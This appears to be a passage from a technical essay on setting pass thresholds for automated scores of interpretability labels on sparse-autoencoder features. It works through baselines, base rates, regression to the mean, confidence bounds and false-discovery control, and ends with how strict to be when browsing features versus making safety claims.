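OpenAI singled out neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, because such a label accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. At a correlation of 0.8, a straight-line fit to the predictions captures $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the variance in the activations. But the fit would capture most of the variance at any score above 0.71, and the 64% applies only to a test set in which half of the excerpts are top-activating.

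*From Input to Output* sets a threshold for each part of its description of a feature. At least 80% of the prompts written to fit the input label must activate the feature, and at least 80% of closely related prompts must not. This is stricter than requiring a harmonic mean of 0.8, which a label could reach with 100% on one measure and 67% on the other. The label for the feature's effects needs a score of 0.5. The link between inputs and effects needs 4 out of 5, which the rubric defines as a clear relation with representative evidence from both sides. A 3 means the relation is plausible but weakly grounded.

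In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) needed reliable labels to train a model that describes features directly from their SAE directions, so they filtered labels from Neuronpedia in two stages. In the first, a language model sees up to 12 activating examples, rates the consistency of the examples and the specificity of the label from 1 to 5, and marks which examples the label fits. A label moves to the second stage if both ratings are at least 3 and it fits at least 75% of the examples. There, it must fit seven of eight examples, with both ratings at 4 or more for training data and at 5 for the strictest test sets. Since every example activates the feature, the share that fits is a form of recall, and only the specificity rating can filter out a label that is too broad.

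*DECODE* (2026), a tool for finding out why labels fail, by default marks features that score below 0.35 as needing revision and leaves the others for people to inspect. Its developers chose 0.35 because it removes low scores while keeping the two categories roughly balanced. That balance depends on the collection of features, so 0.35 may work poorly for another collection.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) typically drops features that score below 3 out of 5 for "interestingness", which doesn't measure whether the label is correct. Unusually, the paper also tests the filter, which raised the share of individual features with statistically significant results but made little difference for groups of related features.

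Tian and colleagues treated automated scores of 0.9 or more as high and 0.6 or less as low, and found exceptions in both groups. Eight features scored above 0.9 even though none of the ten similar texts written for each one activated it. For three of these, the texts may have failed because they began immediately with the words meant to activate the feature. The researchers also looked at eight features that scored 0.6 or less but responded reliably to similar text, and most of these seemed interpretable. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

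### What a score of 0.8 means

A score of 0.8 is impressive only if it is hard to get without a good label. If guessing or a label-free rule scores $b$, we can rescale a score $s$ so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s' = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

| Test | Baseline | 0.8 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on randomly cut passages | About 0 | 0.80 |
| Intruder test of Paulo and Belrose | 0.20 | 0.75 |
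| Three-way choice in the FIND benchmark | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Detection with half of the passages active | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Detection as Karvonen and colleagues run it, with 4 of 14 passages active | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Fuzzing on the stored GPT-2 runs that Chen examined | 0.91 | Below the baseline |

The tests involve different tasks, so rescaling doesn't make them equivalent, but it shows how misleading a shared threshold would be. Paulo and Belrose account for the baseline by calling features with an accuracy of 20% or less clearly uninterpretable and dividing the rest into four 20-point bands.

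The right threshold also depends on the formula for the score. *Beyond Token Scale* uses a harmonic mean computed from four active and four inactive passages. A judge that answers "active" every time scores 0, although its plain accuracy is 0.5. A judge that accepts all four active passages and rejects only one of the four inactive ones has an accuracy of 0.63 but scores 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the second judge's label would pass on accuracy but fail on the harmonic mean.

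Small tests also make some thresholds equivalent. In *From Input to Output*, the share of features passing all three thresholds was 80.0% whether the input threshold was 0.7 or 0.8, but fell to 49.6% at 0.9. The published averages are consistent with five prompts of each kind per label, in which case thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 both require four of the five prompts to behave as predicted, and 0.9 requires all five.

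Even with the same test and formula, a label can pass or fail depending on which inactive passages are chosen, as happened with "the word *stop*" in the earlier detection example.

### How many accepted labels are right

Suppose 30% of an explainer's labels are right, and a test passes 90% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 labels, 270 of the 300 right ones pass, and so do 140 of the 700 wrong ones. Only 270 of the 410 accepted labels, or 66%, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of labels are right, and the test passes a share $s$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted labels that are right is

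$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The starting share can be much lower than 30%. Before building their filter, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from an SAE on one layer of Gemma 3 27B, another of Google's open models. They found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the top examples of 155 features. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45. So 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label (95% confidence interval about 8% to 17%). With that starting share, only 37% of the labels that passed the test above would be right.

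A threshold that worked well for one SAE can therefore work badly for another, even if the test is just as accurate. Researchers need an estimate of $\pi$ to interpret the passes, and they can get one by checking a random sample of labels by hand.

### Four ways to justify a threshold

The lowest defensible pass threshold is a baseline score, which under Chen's criterion is the score of the best rule that doesn't use the label. On the stored GPT-2 fuzzing runs, the language models' average score was below this baseline, so it makes more sense to repair the items in those runs than to set a threshold on them.

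For a single feature, a tester can score its label along with $B$ labels taken from other features. If $j$ of those score at least as high as the real label, the p-value is $(1+j)/(B+1)$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which Méloux and colleagues point out is below 0.05 with $B = 20$. A label can score higher than twenty unrelated labels and still be too broad, so this test can reject useless labels but can't show that the others are good.

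**Human decisions** can set a higher standard. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers a method for language models that predict human preferences. It accepts a model's answer only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$, which it chooses using a small calibration set of human answers. If the model disagrees with people on $k$ of the $n$ answers above $\lambda$, the upper limit on its true disagreement rate is

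$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge \delta\}.$$

The upper limit is the highest disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would still have a probability of at least $\delta$, often 5%. The method starts with a strict threshold and lowers it as long as the upper limit stays below a chosen rate.

The same method could work for feature labels, with the label's score in place of the model's confidence. People would judge a random sample of labels, and the study would lower the threshold until people had rejected too many of the labels above it. To be 95% confident that people would reject no more than 10% of accepted labels, a study needs 29 checked labels above the threshold with no rejections, 46 with one rejection or 61 with two. The sample must come from the same kind of features as the labels the study wants to accept. Raters also need to see inactive passages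 that nearly fit, or they will approve labels that are too broad and the threshold will end up too low.

**Costs** matter because a wrong pass and a wrong rejection rarely do equal harm. If accepting a wrong label costs $C_a$ and rejecting a right one costs $C_r$, accepting a label is worthwhile when its probability of being right is at least

$$\frac{C_a}{C_a+C_r}.$$

We can estimate this probability from the calibration sample as the share of labels with similar scores that people found to be right. Comparing the test above with a stricter version that passes 60% of right labels and 2% of wrong ones shows the effect on a whole collection. Suppose that for someone browsing features, a wrong rejection has a weight of 2 and a wrong pass a weight of 1, while for a safety claim, a wrong pass has a weight of 10 and a wrong rejection a weight of 1.

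| Per 1,000 labels, 300 of them right | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 270 | 180 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 140 | 14 |
| Share of accepted labels that are right | 66% | 93% |
| Total cost when browsing | 200 | 254 |
| Total cost for a safety claim | 1,430 | 260 |

The lenient test is better for browsing and the strict one is far better for the safety claim, although the labels are the same.

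**A tolerable error rate** is easier to agree on than costs. If a study can accept a share $\alpha$ of wrong labels among its passes, the test may pass at most

$$f = \frac{\pi s}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the wrong ones. For $\alpha = 10\%$ and $s = 90\%$, that is 4.3% when 30% of all labels are right, but only 1.3% at the 11.5% that Meng and colleagues found.

### High scores tend to fall

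A feature with an unusually high score has probably had some good luck with its test passages, and the luck won't carry over to a fresh run. If scores average $\mu$ and have reliability $R$ (the ICC across runs), the expected score on a fresh run is

$$\mu + R\,(s-\mu).$$

If scores average 0.5 and have a reliability of 0.5, a feature that scored 0.8 will score $0.5 + 0.5\times 0.3 = 0.65$ on average the next time. If the scores are also roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the feature has only about a 19% chance of reaching 0.8 again.

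Raising the threshold can't always fix this. In the same example, a feature would need to score 1.1 for its expected score on a fresh run to be 0.8, which is impossible. Averaging four runs raises the reliability to 0.8 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so an average score of 0.875 is enough.

Reliability can be lower in practice. For detection on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found an ICC of 0.18 across draws and an average score of about 0.62. A feature that scored 0.80 there would, on average, score about 0.65 on another draw. Each draw also produced a new label, so this estimate applies to rerunning the whole pipeline, not to retesting a fixed label.

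Repeated attempts also give wrong labels more chances to pass. The agent in *From Input to Output* revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds and stops when all the thresholds are met. The share of features that passed rose from 8% to 80%, and the reported scores come from the round the agent selected. Some of that improvement is surely real, but a wrong label with a 20% chance of passing each round would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten. A final test on new prompts would show how much of the improvement is real.

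A **lower confidence bound** protects against luck within a single test. The tester requires the lower end of the score's confidence interval, not just the score itself, to reach 0.8. An accuracy of 0.86 on 200 passages just passes. A perfect score on 14 passages fails, because its lower bound is about 0.77. A perfect score passes only if the test has at least 17 passages. The bounds that Yan and colleagues derive can be used the same way for other measures. In the earlier worked example, measured recall was within 0.14 of its true value, so a measured recall of 0.90 would guarantee a true recall of only 0.76. If the label is the best of several candidates, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, which makes it wider.

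A lower bound covers only the error from sampling passages. It can't correct for a weak scorer or a test set without difficult passages.

### Passing by luck among thousands of features

If 10,000 labels are worthless and each has a 1% chance of passing, about 100 will pass. Méloux and colleagues show a similar effect in an untrained language model with random weights. They ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many directions in its layers for a correlation with sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level.

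The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 features, 5% becomes 0.0005%. This makes even one false pass unlikely, but it rejects many good labels too. Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted labels that are wrong, is usually more practical. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

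$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ labels. Here $q$ is the tolerable rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 labels have p-values of 0.01 or less. Luck would account for at most about 100 of them, so accepting all 1,000 keeps the expected rate at about 10%. If only 200 labels had p-values that low, luck could account for half of them, and the procedure would demand stronger evidence.

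The test behind the p-values determines what counts as a false discovery. If the test compares each label with shuffled labels, the procedure limits the share of accepted labels that are no better than a random one, but "the word *stop*" would still pass easily. Researchers who want labels with an accuracy above 0.8 should test each one against 0.8. A label that gets 180 of 200 passages right then has a p-value of about 0.0001, and one that gets 170 right has a p-value of about 0.04. Among 1,000 labels with $q = 10\%$, the second label would pass only if at least 400 labels had p-values that low.

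Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls a different kind of error. The study took the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE features from the small model Pythia-70M and looked for those that help to predict whether a film review is positive. Each feature got a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same pattern of correlations to the other features but no information of its own about sentiment. A classifier then received both sets, and the statistic

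$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

compares the weight it gave to feature $j$ with the weight it gave to the knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive values are due to luck. For a threshold $t$, let $N_+$ be the number of features with a statistic of at least $t$, and $N_-$ the number with a statistic of $-t$ or lower. The study accepts the $N_+$ features at the smallest $t$ for which

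$$\frac{N_- + 1}{N_+}\le q.$$

With $q = 10\%$, 129 features passed, so at most 11 can have had equally large negative values.

These 129 features may be useful for predicting sentiment, but the study didn't test any labels. A feature could pass with a completely wrong label, and should fail if it only detects river names, however accurate its label is. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, which doesn't follow, because the method limits false selections but not missed ones. Even the limit on false selections is approximate here, because the knockoffs treat activations as normally distributed, while SAE activations are mostly zero.

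A simpler version of the idea would work for labels. It scores each feature once with its own label and once with a label shuffled in from another feature. If 300 real labels and 15 shuffled ones reach a threshold, at most about $(1+15)/300 \approx 5\%$ of the accepted labels are no better than random.

### Fixing the threshold and handling doubtful cases

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the scores can make a method look much better or worse. In *From Input to Output*, changing one threshold at a time produced final pass rates from 16.4% to 80.8%. The lowest came from requiring 5 out of 5 for the link instead of 4. To prevent this, researchers can write down their threshold, test set and scorer in advance. Chen did something similar when comparing two simulators. After a pilot with 40 neurons, Chen fixed the main test and the wording of its possible outcomes, and marked every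 analysis chosen after seeing the data.

A study can set two thresholds instead of one, accept labels that score above the upper one, reject those below the lower one, and send the **uncertain band** between them to human raters. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) handles uncertain verdicts by language models in a similar way. The model first searches the web for more evidence, and if the verdict is still uncertain, a person decides. For feature labels, more evidence would mean more test passages, which cost less than human time. The number of labels people can check limits how wide the band can be.

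Raters checking these labels should look for the pattern themselves before reading the label. *DECODE* has its users do this because it helps them notice patterns that the explainers missed. Raters should also check a random sample of labels outside the uncertain band. Tian and colleagues' eight unresponsive features all scored above 0.9, so checking only a band from 0.6 to 0.8 would have missed them all.

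Whatever the threshold, a paper should report the full distribution of scores. Suppose all of one method's labels score 0.78, while half of another's score 0.82 and the rest score 0.10. With a threshold of 0.8, the first method has a pass rate of 0% and the second has 50%, although most users would prefer the first. A histogram shows this difference and lets readers apply their own thresholds.

### How strict to be

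For **browsing**, a low threshold is enough, or none if each label appears next to its score. Someone looking for features related to deception can open ten candidates and discard seven, but won't find a feature whose label the threshold has hidden. Méloux and colleagues likewise exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements because it is meant to generate hypotheses. Those hypotheses still need to be tested on new data.

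**Comparing methods** usually requires no threshold, since average scores on the same features and passages retain more information than pass rates. If a study reports pass rates, it should give them at several thresholds. *From Input to Output* tried 27 combinations of its three thresholds. Revising the descriptions raised the pass rate in all of them, by 6 to 72 percentage points depending on the combination.

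A **safety claim** needs much stricter standards because it often depends on several labels all being right. If it relies on ten labels, each with a 93% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is less than half. To raise that chance to 95%, each label needs about a 99.5% chance of being right. A team can't establish an error rate that low from agreement with people on 38 of 40 features, or from a high score on a few dozen passages. But with only ten labels to check, it can test each one on thousands of new passages, including weak activations and near misses, and intervene on the feature if the claim is about what the feature does.
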